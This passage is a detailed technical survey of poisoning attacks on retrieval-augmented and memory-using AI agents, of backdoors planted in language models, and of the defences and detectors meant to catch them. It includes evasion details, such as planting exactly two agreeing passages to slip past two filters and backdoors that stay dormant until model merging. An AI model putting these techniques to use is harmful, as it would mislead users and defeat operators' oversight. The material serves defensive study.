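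Many agents keep a memory of earlier tasks and retrieve similar ones when planning, which gives attackers another corpus to poison. Xu and colleagues list three attacks, AgentPoison, MemoryGraft and MINJA, that plant records in this memory to influence later plans or actions. If the bank's agent kept notes on how it had resolved complaints, it could treat one false note as a precedent for every similar complaint, including those in other customers' sessions.

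Zou and colleagues tested a simpler case, an agent that searches a poisoned corpus over several steps. The attack worked 72%, 58% and 52% of the time on the three question sets, well below the rates for ordinary RAG. The agent writes its own search queries, which may differ from the question the attacker prepared for.

Of the 64 attack papers in the survey by Xu and colleagues, 31 describe attacks meant to affect many questions or records that the attacker can't list in advance. Only two of the survey's 56 defence papers address such attacks.

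### Why a false answer looks well supported

A poisoned passage can state a false fact, such as a wrong fee, without using strange characters or hidden commands. A prompt injection filter can miss it because the filter looks for instructions. The passages are usually fluent because a language model wrote them.

Some filters use perplexity to detect unnatural text. Yang and colleagues found that their poisoned passages for Natural Questions had an average perplexity of 55.5, compared with 31.7 for clean ones. The two ranges overlapped so much that any cut-off would either miss many poisoned passages or discard many clean ones. Zou and colleagues tried removing duplicate passages, which had no effect because no two of the poisoned texts were identical. Rephrasing the question before the search reduced the attack's success rate on Natural Questions only from 97% to 87%.

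A grounding check is meant to catch a model that makes things up. It compares the answer with the retrieved passages and flags claims that the passages don't support. In the example with five poisoned passages, the £40 answer would pass because every passage supports it. If the model ignored the passages and gave the correct fee from its own knowledge, the check would flag it.

If one poisoned passage were retrieved with four clean ones, the £40 answer would still pass a check that requires only one supporting source. A stricter check might detect that the sources disagree, but it couldn't determine which was right. A CorruptRAG-style passage even includes an explanation for the disagreement.

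Most defences designed for retrieval therefore compare the passages with each other, or test how each one affects the answer.

### Answering from one passage at a time

RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. A poisoned passage can corrupt the answer generated from it but not the answers generated from other passages.

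This isolation makes it possible to prove that an attack will fail, and the simplest version of the proof uses a vote. Suppose that before the attack, $a$ of the retrieved passages would give the correct answer and the rest would give none. The attacker then gets $m$ poisoned passages into the top $k$. In the worst case, each of them displaces a passage that would have voted correctly, so the correct answer still wins if

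$$a - m > m, \quad \text{or} \quad m < \frac{a}{2}$$

If all five retrieved passages contain the correct fee, the vote still returns it when poisoned passages replace any two of them, whatever the replacements contain. If only three contain it, the vote can tolerate only one such replacement. A majority of unpoisoned passages is therefore not enough, because enough of them must also contain the answer.

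The proof depends on $m$, which the operator of a live system doesn't know. The standard PoisonedRAG attack can poison all five retrieved passages, in which case the guarantee no longer applies. Isolation also works better for questions that a single passage can answer. Many HotpotQA questions require facts from two documents, so an unpoisoned passage on its own may yield no vote.

In tests by other researchers, RobustRAG and TrustRAG gave modest protection and made answering much slower. Yang and colleagues found that RobustRAG reduced the success rate of their strongest attack only from 72.2% to 69.2%, and increased the time to answer 100 questions from 3.4 minutes to 25.3. TrustRAG, which also draws on the model's own knowledge to resolve conflicts between passages, reduced the success rate to 48.0% and took 16.8 minutes.

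### Filtering passages after retrieval

GuardRAG looks for groups of unusually similar passages. Poisoned passages written to support the same false answer tend to have similar embeddings, while clean passages on the same subject vary more. Jiao and colleagues found that in 896 of 900 cases where the search returned several poisoned passages, those passages were closer to each other than to the clean ones.

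The method first retrieves ten passages instead of five and removes near-duplicates. It then sorts the rest into clusters by similarity and gives each cluster a score:

$$S = \cos(q, \mu) \times \log(n + 1) \times \frac{1}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ is the centre of the cluster, $n$ is the number of passages in it, $\sigma$ is their average distance from the centre and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A cluster scores highly if it is relevant to the question, large and compact. With invented values, five poisoned passages with a relevance of 0.9 and a $\sigma$ of 0.3 would score about 5.4, while three clean passages with a relevance of 0.85 and a $\sigma$ of 0.5 would score about 2.4. GuardRAG deletes the highest-scoring cluster that has at least three passages.

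The table shows attack success rates on HotpotQA, in percent, when three or five of the ten passages were poisoned.

| Defence | Llama-2-13B, three | Llama-2-13B, five | GPT-4o, three | GPT-4o, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 77 | 32 | 30 |
| RobustRAG | 33 | 62 | 30 | 33 |
| GuardRAG | 3 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

GuardRAG needs no extra calls to the language model, only the embeddings and the clustering. It also did fairly well against attackers who knew about it. When Jiao and colleagues split the five poisoned passages into two groups with different content, the attack success rate was 6%. When they chose passages using feedback from the defence, it rose to 23%, compared with 77% without GuardRAG.

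The minimum cluster size leaves a serious gap, though. A single ToxicRAG-style passage can't form a cluster of three, so GuardRAG will normally leave it in the prompt. GuardRAG also has no minimum score, so it deletes a cluster whenever at least one is large enough, even if nothing is poisoned. In a test without poison, Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages, and the share of correct answers fell from 90% to 72%. The bank could have the same problem, because several pages of its website might well state the same fee in similar words.

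A lone poisoned passage is the case for which Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, designed their filter. (An unrelated defence has the same name.) The system answers once with all the passages, then once more with each passage left out in turn. Each passage gets a score for how much its removal matters:

$$A_i = (1 - s_i) + 0.5 \max(0, \Delta H_i)$$

In this formula, $s_i$ is the similarity between the answers with and without passage $i$, and $\Delta H_i$ is how much the model's uncertainty falls when that passage is removed. The filter discards the passage with the highest score before the model generates its final answer. With five passages, the model has to generate six answers, though a developer can run most of these generations in parallel.

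In tests on Natural Questions with 10% of the data poisoned, the filter cut the attack success rate from 10.1% to zero. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the attack seldom worked even without a defence, and Kumar and colleagues ran each test once, with between 33 and 190 questions open to attack. Zero successes in 33 questions would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%. Kumar and colleagues had not yet tested the filter on PoisonedRAG. The filter can also discard an unpoisoned passage if it is the only one containing the answer, since removing it changes the answer too.

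Two poisoned passages that agree would defeat this method. Removing either one leaves the other in place, so the answer barely changes and neither gets a high score. Two passages are also normally too few for GuardRAG to detect, so an attacker who plants exactly two might get past both filters. In tests by Zou and colleagues, attacks with two poisoned passages out of five succeeded 76% of the time.

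### Measuring consensus inside a second model

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also compares passages with each other, but it uses the internal activations of a separate model that the defender chooses. It first runs the question alone through this model and records the final hidden state $h_0$, then adds passage $i$ to the question and records $h_i$. The difference, $h_i - h_0$, represents how the passage changed the hidden state. Subtracting the average difference removes what all the passages have in common, mainly their topic, and leaves a vector $z_i$ for each one.

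The method then finds the geometric median of these vectors, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$c = \arg\min_x \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert x - z_i \rVert$$

Outliers pull this point much less than they pull an average. If three honest passages sit at 0 on a line and two poisoned ones sit at 10, the average is 4 but the median is 0. RAGSentinel keeps at most half of the passages, rounded up, favouring those close to the median and to their nearest neighbours. For five passages, it runs the second model six times and calls the main model once.

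Quan and colleagues prove that the method keeps only clean passages if two main assumptions hold. More than half of the retrieved passages must be clean, and their vectors must be close to one another and clearly separate from those of the poisoned passages. They report low attack success rates across three question sets and three families of language models, including against attackers who knew how the method worked.

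The separation assumption is harder to rely on than it might seem from the proof. Quan and colleagues don't claim that every false passage produces a distinct vector. The second model might produce very similar vectors for two passages that differ only in whether the fee is £10 or £40. An operator can't check the assumption for a live question without already knowing which passages are false.

*RevPRAG* (2024) instead looks for signs of poisoning in the activations of the model that writes the answer. A bank that rents its model through an API couldn't use this method because it couldn't see the activations.

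### Tracing a wrong answer to its document

When a customer complains about a wrong fee, the bank can try to find the document responsible and delete it. The search is far easier if the logs record which passages went into each answer.

RAGForensics and RAGOrigin are two methods for tracing a wrong answer to the poisoned documents behind it. RAGForensics starts from a suspect answer and uses a language model to check which retrieved texts support it, so it can help only after the system has given the wrong answer and someone has noticed.

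Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, propose a method called TRACE that runs before the model answers. It measures how strongly each token in a passage affects the model's tendency to begin with a stock phrase $y$, such as "Yes, the answer is:". For a token with embedding $x_i$ in a text $x$, the influence is

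$$\lVert \nabla_{x_i} \log P(y \mid x) \rVert_2$$

which is large if a small change to the token would change the probability of $y$ a lot. TRACE collects the most influential words from each passage and looks for ones that recur in several passages. It then repeats the test with those words in place of the stock phrase. If influential words still recur, it raises an alarm, and the words often reveal the attacker's answer.

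With its most sensitive settings, TRACE detected 99% of the PoisonedRAG attacks on Natural Questions with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 96% for RAGForensics. It took 1.2 seconds per question, while RAGForensics took 9.0. TRACE requires access to the model's gradients, so customers who rent a model can't use it.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle. With more balanced settings, TRACE detected about 88% of attacks and raised an alarm on 13% of questions with no poisoned passage. If 10 of every 10,000 questions led the bank's assistant to retrieve a poisoned passage, TRACE would detect about nine of them and raise roughly 1,300 false alarms.

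TRACE can raise false alarms when honest passages agree, because they also share influential words. When Chen and colleagues assembled 17 sets of passages in which at least three honest sources supported the correct answer, the false-alarm rate rose to 39%. TRACE also can't detect most attacks that use a single poisoned passage, because a word has to recur in at least three or four of the five passages, depending on the settings.

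### When poison outnumbers honest passages

If most of the retrieved passages are poisoned, a method based on agreement can favor them over the honest ones. In the example on a line, with two honest passages at 0 and three poisoned ones at 10, the geometric median moves to 10, so RAGSentinel would treat the honest passages as outliers. RobustRAG's vote would go to the false answer for the same reason.

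GuardRAG can still work in this situation, because it removes the tightest group instead of relying on the largest. In its main tests, however, it drew on ten passages, half of them honest. With only the first five passages, three of them poisoned, it kept the attack success rate at 8%. But the model answered only 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 86% with ten passages, because removing poisoned passages doesn't supply an answer that the remaining ones lack.

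Comparing passages doesn't help when there is only one source. The bank might launch an account that its own pages don't yet describe, and an attacker could be the first to post about its fees on the forum. The search would return that post, and no other passage would contradict it. Leaving the post out would change the answer, but so would leaving out an honest post. The model can't check the post against its own knowledge, because the account is newer than its training data.

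The bank then has to rely on knowing who wrote the passage. Xu and colleagues count 42 papers on attacks that begin by poisoning the corpus, but only four on defences that mainly protect the corpus, for example by recording where documents came from. The bank could restrict its answers about fees to information from pages that only its own staff can edit. That would stop the forum poster, but not an employee with access to those pages.

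## Why checks on inputs and outputs miss a backdoor

Controlling who can edit a page does nothing about a backdoor in the model's weights. If the bank can't read the weights, it has to test the model before release and check its inputs and outputs afterwards. The claim that such checks cannot detect a backdoor rests on separate arguments about how rarely the trigger appears, how many false alarms a detector raises, how ordinary the trigger and payload can look, and whether the filter has the same fault as the model.

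### Rare triggers in test data

Suppose a trigger occurs in one input per million, and a tester draws 100,000 inputs at random from the same traffic. The probability that none of them contains the trigger is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$$

The tester would need about 3 million inputs for a 95% chance of including at least one with the trigger. If the backdoor works only half the time, the tester would need about twice as many for the same chance of producing the payload. The tester also has to notice the payload when it appears.

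Even this is too optimistic for a secret string, because customers never type it and test questions drawn from ordinary traffic won't contain it, however many there are. It is too pessimistic for the bank's street name. If one question in 10,000 mentions the street, about ten of 100,000 test questions will mention it. The tester will almost certainly have the evidence, but could easily overlook ten fund recommendations among 100,000 answers.

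The argument from rare triggers applies to people who read a sample of the logs. If 10 of 10 million requests contain the trigger and reviewers read a random 1% of all requests, the chance that they read none of the ten is $0.99^{10}$, again about 90%. The argument doesn't apply to a filter that processes every live request, because the filter receives the trigger whenever the model does.

### False alarms

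A filter on all 10 million requests has the opposite problem. Suppose it catches 90% of triggered requests and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others.

| Requests | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the trigger | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Without the trigger | about 100,000 | about 9,900,000 | 9,999,990 |

Only about one alarm in 11,000 is real. At one minute per alarm, an analyst would need almost 1,700 hours to review them all.

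The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million for half the alarms to be real. Confirming a rate that low would take more than 3 million clean inputs with no false alarms, but researchers typically test these detectors on a few hundred or a few thousand.

The damage depends on what the bank does with an alarm. If it blocks the answer, 1% of its customers' questions go unanswered for no reason. If it passes the request to a second check with the same error rates, and the two checks fail independently, about eight real alarms and 1,000 false ones remain, which a small team could review.

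The number of successes an attacker needs also matters. Someone stealing one set of credentials may need only one, but someone promoting a fund needs thousands of customers to get the recommendation. With 10,000 triggered requests instead of 10, the original filter would raise 9,000 real alarms, or about one in twelve of all alarms.

### Odd words and ordinary ones

An input filter can recognise a trigger only if something about it is unusual. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, designed a filter that looks for words that don't belong in a sentence. A small language model, GPT-2, computes the perplexity of the input, $p_0$, and then its perplexity without each word in turn, $p_i$. Each word gets the score

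$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

A high score means the text becomes much more natural without the word. ONION deletes words that score above a threshold and passes the rest to the model. It needs only the input text, so the bank could put it in front of a model it rents.

In tests on text classifiers with five kinds of attack, ONION lowered the attack success rate by an average of 56 percentage points and clean accuracy by about one point. In one attack on movie reviews, it worked by deleting the triggers, which were meaningless words. It deleted about 76% of them. The attack succeeded 18% of the time when ONION deleted the trigger and every time ONION missed it. When the trigger was a whole sentence about watching a film, ONION reduced the success rate on movie reviews only from 100% to 76%.

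ONION works less well on fluent triggers. *TrapVLA* (2026) tested it on instructions for robots, using triggers that read like normal parts of the instruction. At the default threshold, ONION removed some part of the trigger from 4 of 148 instructions and never removed a whole trigger. At the most aggressive threshold, it removed some part of the trigger from 84, but it also altered 94.6% of the clean instructions. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), where the trigger was an emotional style of writing, ONION did little better than random guessing.

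An attacker can also spread the trigger over many words. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes BITE, an attack whose trigger is a collection of natural words that already correlate with the attacker's label in the training data. BITE strengthens those correlations.

ONION can miss odd words as well. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a Llama chat model and counted a detection only if the payload disappeared after filtering. On two of three question sets, ONION detected fewer than 4% of inputs with rare-word triggers. The paper attributes ONION's poor results to its focus on single words, but that doesn't explain these misses, because the triggers were single words. It would explain ONION's failure on triggers made of style or sentence structure.

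Triggers made of ordinary text are hard for an input filter to block. The bank can't delete every street name from its customers' questions, and a coding agent can't do its job if a filter removes file paths. But this problem doesn't apply to a check that examines only the output.

### Plausible payloads

Suppose a backdoored coding agent writes a correct configuration file except for one host name, which points to the attacker's server. The file is valid and the program runs. A reviewer who doesn't know which hosts the company uses has no reason to object, but a simple script with a list of approved hosts would catch the change. Likewise, a filter can spot a slightly wrong transfer fee only if it has the correct fee to compare it with.

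Some payloads have no reference answer because they aren't wrong. The bank's assistant may recommend the attacker's fund without a backdoor too. The formula for a backdoor given earlier shows how much one answer can reveal. An answer $y$ to a question $x$ is evidence for the backdoor in proportion to

$$\frac{p_t(y \mid x)}{p_b(y \mid x)}$$

the probability of that answer under the attacker's distribution divided by its probability under the normal one. If a clean assistant recommends the fund in 10% of its answers to savings questions and the triggered assistant does so in 94%, the ratio is 9.4. Suppose the odds that a given street name is a trigger start at one in a million. One recommendation raises them to about one in 100,000. A perfect detector that knew both distributions couldn't get more out of that single answer.

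Several answers together can provide much stronger evidence than one. If the assistant recommended the fund in seven separate conversations about the same street, the combined ratio would be $9.4^7$, or about 6.5 million, and the odds would be better than six to one that the street name was a trigger. The bank's logs would contain this evidence, but a filter that judges one conversation at a time would never combine it. An analyst would have to think of grouping the answers by street.

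A single output can reveal a more drastic payload. The clean models in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* never produced the attacker's download command, so one appearance of it was strong evidence of a backdoor. The study leaves open whether pretraining poison could plant a subtler payload as durably, such as a security flaw tailored to each program the agent edits.

### Filters that share the model's fault

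Two checks that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss only 1% if their failures are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same attacks.

If a company builds its filter from the same base model as its assistant, or from another model trained on much of the same web text, poisoned documents in that text could affect both. In the agent study, some poisoned documents presented the attacker's command as a routine installation step. An assistant trained on them may learn to run the command, and a filter trained on them could learn to treat it as normal.

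This argument is plausible, but it has less experimental support than the others. Two models can learn different things from the same documents, and the filter also has a different task. Still, the bank shouldn't multiply the two error rates without evidence that the failures are independent.

Using a very different model for the check can also cause false alarms. The defence CleanGen compares the assistant's token probabilities with those of a second model, which must be clean. When Wang and colleagues tested it on a set of common-sense questions, it wrongly flagged an average of 54% of clean inputs. They suspect this happened because the two models differed too much in size and fine-tuning. A more similar model would probably disagree less often on clean inputs, but would also be more likely to have learned from the same poisoned data.

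### STRIP and triggers that always win

Other detectors test how the model responds to the trigger, so they can catch one that doesn't look odd. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) relies on the trigger working on any input, which attackers usually want.

STRIP blends an incoming image with many other images and gives each blend to the classifier. If the image is a clean handwritten 8, blending it with other digits makes the predictions vary. If it carries a trigger for the label 7, the classifier keeps answering 7. STRIP measures this with entropy, averaged over $N$ blends and summed over the possible labels:

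$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

Here $y_{n,i}$ is the probability the classifier gives to label $i$ for blend $n$. $H$ is 1 if the classifier gives two labels probability 1/2 each on every blend, and 0 if it gives one label probability 1 on every blend. STRIP raises an alarm when $H$ is unusually low.

To run STRIP, a defender needs the model's output probabilities and a small set of clean images, but not the model's weights. With the threshold set to reject 1% of clean images, STRIP missed less than 1% of images containing a trigger overall. It also worked on large triggers and nearly transparent ones.

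STRIP doesn't work well when the trigger depends on the rest of the input. Gao and colleagues planted a trigger that made a classifier label seven kinds of picture, such as cats and aeroplanes, as horses. The trigger worked on 98.2% of those pictures but on only 12.4% of trucks. They concluded that STRIP isn't effective against such triggers, because a defender who has no triggered examples can't set a suitable threshold. The backdoor in the coding agent had a similar condition, since it needed both a keyword and a particular tool.

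An attacker who knows about STRIP can also train the model to behave normally under blending. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) did this by matching the entropy of triggered images to that of clean ones, so no threshold could separate them.

STRIP also relies on a fixed list of labels. A chat assistant can phrase the same recommendation in many ways, so a backdoor detector for chat assistants needs a different way to measure whether the answer has changed.

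### BEAT and the refused request

In *Probe before You Talk*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found such a measure for backdoors that make an assistant comply with harmful requests. Their method, BEAT, only requires sending the assistant text and reading its reply.

The defender first chooses a harmful request that the model reliably refuses, called the probe. When a customer sends a message, BEAT joins it to the probe and submits both. An ordinary message leaves the refusal in place. A message with the trigger switches off the model's refusals in general, so the model starts to answer the probe too. BEAT raises an alarm if

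$$D\big(M(\cdot \mid p),\; M(\cdot \mid p + x)\big) > \epsilon$$

where $M$ is the model's distribution over answers, $p$ is the probe, $x$ is the customer's message, $D$ measures how far apart the two distributions are and $\epsilon$ is the threshold. Since the defender can't read the distributions directly, BEAT samples ten replies of ten words each and compares their meanings with those of ten replies to the probe alone. A refusal normally shows in the first few words, and longer samples made detection worse.

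Yi and colleagues tested BEAT against three attacks through fine-tuning data and five through human feedback. Its average AUC was 0.996, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. At a threshold that flagged 5% of untriggered messages, BEAT caught every triggered one. It worked on two open models and on GPT-3.5-turbo, whose weights are private. A trigger made of sentence structure was harder to detect, since joining the message to the probe can disturb the structure. For that trigger, the AUC was 0.937 with one probe and 0.965 with three.

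BEAT would not detect the bank's fund backdoor, because the street name doesn't affect refusals. Li and colleagues found the same kind of limit when they tested BEAT on six text classifiers whose triggers changed a label. At a 5% false-alarm rate, BEAT caught between 0% and 2% of triggered inputs.

They also tested it on five smaller models (one to four billion parameters) that had the kind of backdoor it was designed for. It again caught no more than 2%. In one model the AUC was 0.04, meaning that clean messages almost always changed the reply to the probe more than triggered ones did. Li and colleagues attribute this to the models' weak safety training, which leaves little refusal for a trigger to remove.

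That can't be the whole explanation. In companion tests of the same attack, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refused all 50 harmful requests without the trigger and complied with at least 80% of those with it. Yet BEAT caught only 2% of that model's triggered inputs. Operators should therefore test BEAT on their own models before relying on it, for example by planting a backdoor in a copy of the model.

An operator can also miss a backdoor by testing a model before merging it with another. In *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Unalignment Against Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that stays dormant until a developer merges the model's weights with those of another fine-tuned model. On three models, BEAT's AUC was between 0.50 and 0.57 before merging and between 0.94 and 1.00 after. The unmerged models refused harmful requests with or without the trigger, so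 there was no backdoor behavior for BEAT to detect. If the bank merges a downloaded model with its own, a clean scan of the download is weak evidence that the model its customers will use is safe.

### ConfGuard and the memorised sentence

Wang and colleagues propose ConfGuard, which ignores the input and monitors the model's confidence in each token it generates. If an attacker puts the same payload sentence in 10% of a dataset of 10,000 examples, three passes of training expose the model to that sentence 3,000 times and to each clean answer only three times. When the trigger appears, the model produces the payload with unusually high confidence.

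ConfGuard raises an alarm when more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 0.99. In an ordinary answer, the model usually soon reaches a point where several words would fit, and the count returns to zero. The method needs only the probability of the most likely token, which some commercial interfaces provide. It added 0.02 seconds to an average response time of 5.42 seconds, while ONION roughly doubled the response time.

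Wang and colleagues tested ConfGuard on three models and three question sets with five triggers, including rare words, a sentence structure and writing styles such as Shakespeare's. Its average detection rates were between 94.1% and 99.8%. Ordinary-looking triggers did little to help the attacker avoid detection, because ConfGuard doesn't search for the trigger.

False-alarm rates averaged between 1.4% and 18.6%. The highest rate came from Qwen on a set of common-sense questions. The researchers suspect that Qwen had already trained on similar questions, which could make it very confident in its answers without a backdoor. The tests also stopped each answer at 50 tokens, and longer answers would give ordinary text more chances to produce a confident run.

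In every test, the payload was one of three fixed strings. The bank's assistant could recommend the fund in different words each time, without producing a long memorised run of tokens. A changed host name might be shorter than ten tokens. *BackFlush* (2026) argues that ConfGuard and similar methods mostly assume narrow, explicit triggers and don't extend to misinformation. This claim comes from its review of earlier work rather than an experiment, but it is consistent with how ConfGuard works.

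### Published error rates in live traffic

The next table applies the detectors' published error rates to the 10 million requests, ten of which contain the trigger. The figures for ONION come from tests by Yi and colleagues, who used its scores to raise alarms instead of to delete words. The table can't be used to rank the methods, because the rows come from different attacks and tasks, and STRIP's figures come from tests on images.

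| Detector | What it needs | Triggered inputs caught | Clean inputs flagged | False alarms in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | Input text | 0–100%, depending on the trigger | 5% | 500,000 |
| STRIP | Output probabilities, clean images | Over 99% | 1% | 100,000 |
| BEAT | Text in and out | 100% | 5% | 500,000 |
| ConfGuard | Probability of the top token | 94.1–99.8% | 1.4–18.6% | 140,000–1,860,000 |

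Even the detectors that caught nearly every attack would raise so many false alarms that the ten real ones would be hard to find. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, and BEAT separated the two groups so well that it could probably use one without missing many more attacks. But tests on a few hundred messages can't show how it would perform at a rate of one false alarm in a million.

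False alarms are easier to manage if the detector runs only where an attack could do serious damage. Suppose the bank's agent moves money in 1,000 of the 10 million requests, and the bank applies BEAT only to those. A 5% false-alarm rate would then mean about 50 extra reviews.

### Recognising harm without finding the cause

ONION, STRIP, BEAT and ConfGuard all check for signs of a backdoor, while a filter that blocks dangerous commands checks for harm, whatever caused it. If the bank's agent suddenly tries to download and run a script from an unknown server, the bank can block the command without knowing whether the cause was a backdoor, an instruction hidden in a web page or a mistake.

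*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* recommends limiting what an agent can do because, whatever the trigger is, the agent must eventually issue a command. An operator can run the agent in a sandbox that limits what it can reach, give it only the permissions it needs, allow only listed commands, or ask a person to approve risky ones. These measures don't depend on recognising the trigger, which could be something as ordinary as a company's name in a file path.

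Rules that restrict actions also make the false-alarm problem easier. If a hidden instruction in a web page triggers an alarm, a backdoor detector has made a mistake, but a rule against unknown downloads has worked as intended. The rule will still block some legitimate work, because developers also install software this way. People who have to approve many harmless commands may also stop reading them. A list of trusted servers would reduce both problems. Inspecting the downloaded script once is not enough, since the attacker can replace it later without changing the model.

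Blocking the command leaves the backdoor in the weights, and the backdoor could have other payloads that the rule doesn't cover. To look for the cause, the operator can replay the logged request with parts removed. If the command disappears whenever a certain file path is missing, the path is probably the trigger. But the replay doesn't show that someone planted the trigger. The model might have learned the association from legitimate documentation saying that machines with that path need a set-up script.

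The blocked request still gives the operator an input that triggers the behaviour. Before release, a tester might have needed to try millions of random inputs to find one. If nobody recognises the payload as harmful, as with the fund recommendation, the operator has no flagged input to start investigating from.

### Impossible, unlikely or costly

Runtime checks can detect some backdoors. BEAT and ConfGuard found nearly all the triggered inputs in the attacks they suited, without access to the weights. Cryptographers have proved that some specially constructed backdoors are undetectable to anyone who can only query the model, but the backdoors in these experiments came from ordinary training on poisoned data.

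Random testing before release is unlikely to find a rare trigger. If a trigger appears in one in a million inputs, 100,000 random tests have about a 10% chance of including it, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 3 million. If the trigger is a secret string, ordinary traffic will not contain it no matter how many inputs are tested. The operator can still stop a dangerous command at run time, but this means restricting permissions, requiring approvals and blocking some legitimate work.

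Checks on inputs and outputs are most likely to miss a backdoor when the trigger looks like ordinary input and the payload looks like a plausible answer. A filter that judges one exchange at a time then has almost no evidence of the backdoor, and a better classifier can't supply it. The bank would need information from outside the exchange, such as a fee table, a list of approved hosts or the assistant's answers to other customers, or access to the training data or the model itself.

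## What has been proved about detecting backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that the supplier of a classifier can give the finished model a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing will find, even if the tester chooses every input with care.

In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly plans to charge applicants for telling them which small details to change, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves the loan. The bank will test the classifier before using it, so the company must hide the scheme from those tests.

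### Digital signatures

A digital signature lets anyone check who wrote a message. The writer generates two keys together, a secret signing key and a public verification key. The writer uses the signing key to compute a signature, a string of bits that depends on both the message and the key. Anyone can use the verification key to check that a signature fits a message, but it doesn't help them produce one. Even someone who has seen many signed messages can't sign a new one without the signing key.

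Trying every possible string would eventually produce a valid signature, but with long keys this would take far too long. The security proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

A secret password would be a weaker trigger than a signature, because the model would have to contain the password in some form, and someone who reads the weights might extract it. To check a signature, the model only has to contain the verification key.

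### A model that checks for a signature

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues split each input into three parts. Most of the application is $w$, a single bit $y$ encodes the answer the attacker wants, and $\sigma$ is the space where a signature could go. If $h$ is the original classifier, the backdoored one is

$$\tilde h(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w, y) \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

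Let 1 mean approval and −1 rejection. To get a loan approved, the company sets $y$ to 0, signs $(w, y)$ with its secret key and writes the signature into $\sigma$. If a signature has $n$ bits, at most $n + 1$ bits of the application change. Each application needs its own signature, so the bank can't stop the scheme by blocking a signature it has caught.

The proof starts from the fact that the two classifiers can disagree only on inputs that contain a valid signature. If a tester without the signing key could efficiently find an input on which they disagree, the tester could also efficiently forge signatures. So if forgery is infeasible, finding such an input is infeasible too, and the tester gets the same answers from both classifiers.

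Having the weights doesn't help the tester find a triggered input, because the verification key they contain can't be used to sign inputs. But Choi and Wu (2026) point out in *Backdoors in ML Models*, a set of MIT lecture notes, that someone with the weights could inspect the part of the network that verifies signatures. The bank could therefore know that its classifier has a backdoor and still be unable to trigger it.

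Choi and Wu also describe a simple countermeasure, which is to write random bits over the part of every input where the signature would appear. This works only if the bank knows which part that is and doesn't need the information in it.

### A backdoor hidden from someone who reads the weights

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also proved a separate result about a defender who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, which trains a small network of the form

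$$h(x) = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The method draws the numbers in each $g_i$ at random from a normal distribution, and training adjusts only the weights $w_i$. The dishonest trainer runs the correct algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random draws.

The tampered draws lie in thin, evenly spaced layers along a secret direction. If the trainer adds a certain secret vector to an input, every $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ shifts by about a whole number plus one half. Since $\cos(2\pi(t + \tfrac12)) = -\cos(2\pi t)$, every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer.

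Someone who knew the direction would see the layers immediately, but to anyone else the draws look like ordinary random numbers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that efficiently distinguishing these draws from ordinary random numbers would require solving lattice problems, whose difficulty much of post-quantum cryptography relies on.

This backdoor is easier to steal than the signature version. The same vector works on every input, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the vector and use it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that someone without the secret vector can efficiently find manipulations at least as strong as the backdoor's, so the backdoor may give its owner no real advantage even though it is well hidden.

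The proof also covers only networks with a single hidden layer and weights from a known random distribution, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of weights in a pretrained model, so it is hard to prove that a backdoored model's weights look like a clean one's. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the idea to modern networks but, for this reason, lacks a full proof.

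Bogdanov and colleagues proved that a backdoor in a deep network can be hard to detect under three conditions. The first layer must be a random matrix that compresses the input and stays fixed during training, the later layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. If the first layer compresses the input heavily, even unlimited computing power barely helps to tell the backdoored network from a clean one. Their backdoor makes very different inputs produce almost the same output.

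Another construction covers language models, but it relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic way of scrambling programs that is still impractical. As Bogdanov and colleagues point out, even the clean models in that construction must contain scrambled programs, so it doesn't describe an ordinary chat assistant.

### When a defender can recognise the trigger

A defender may have an easier task at run time, when there is a particular input to judge. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

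1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from a known class.
2. Chance selects a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on $x^*$, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

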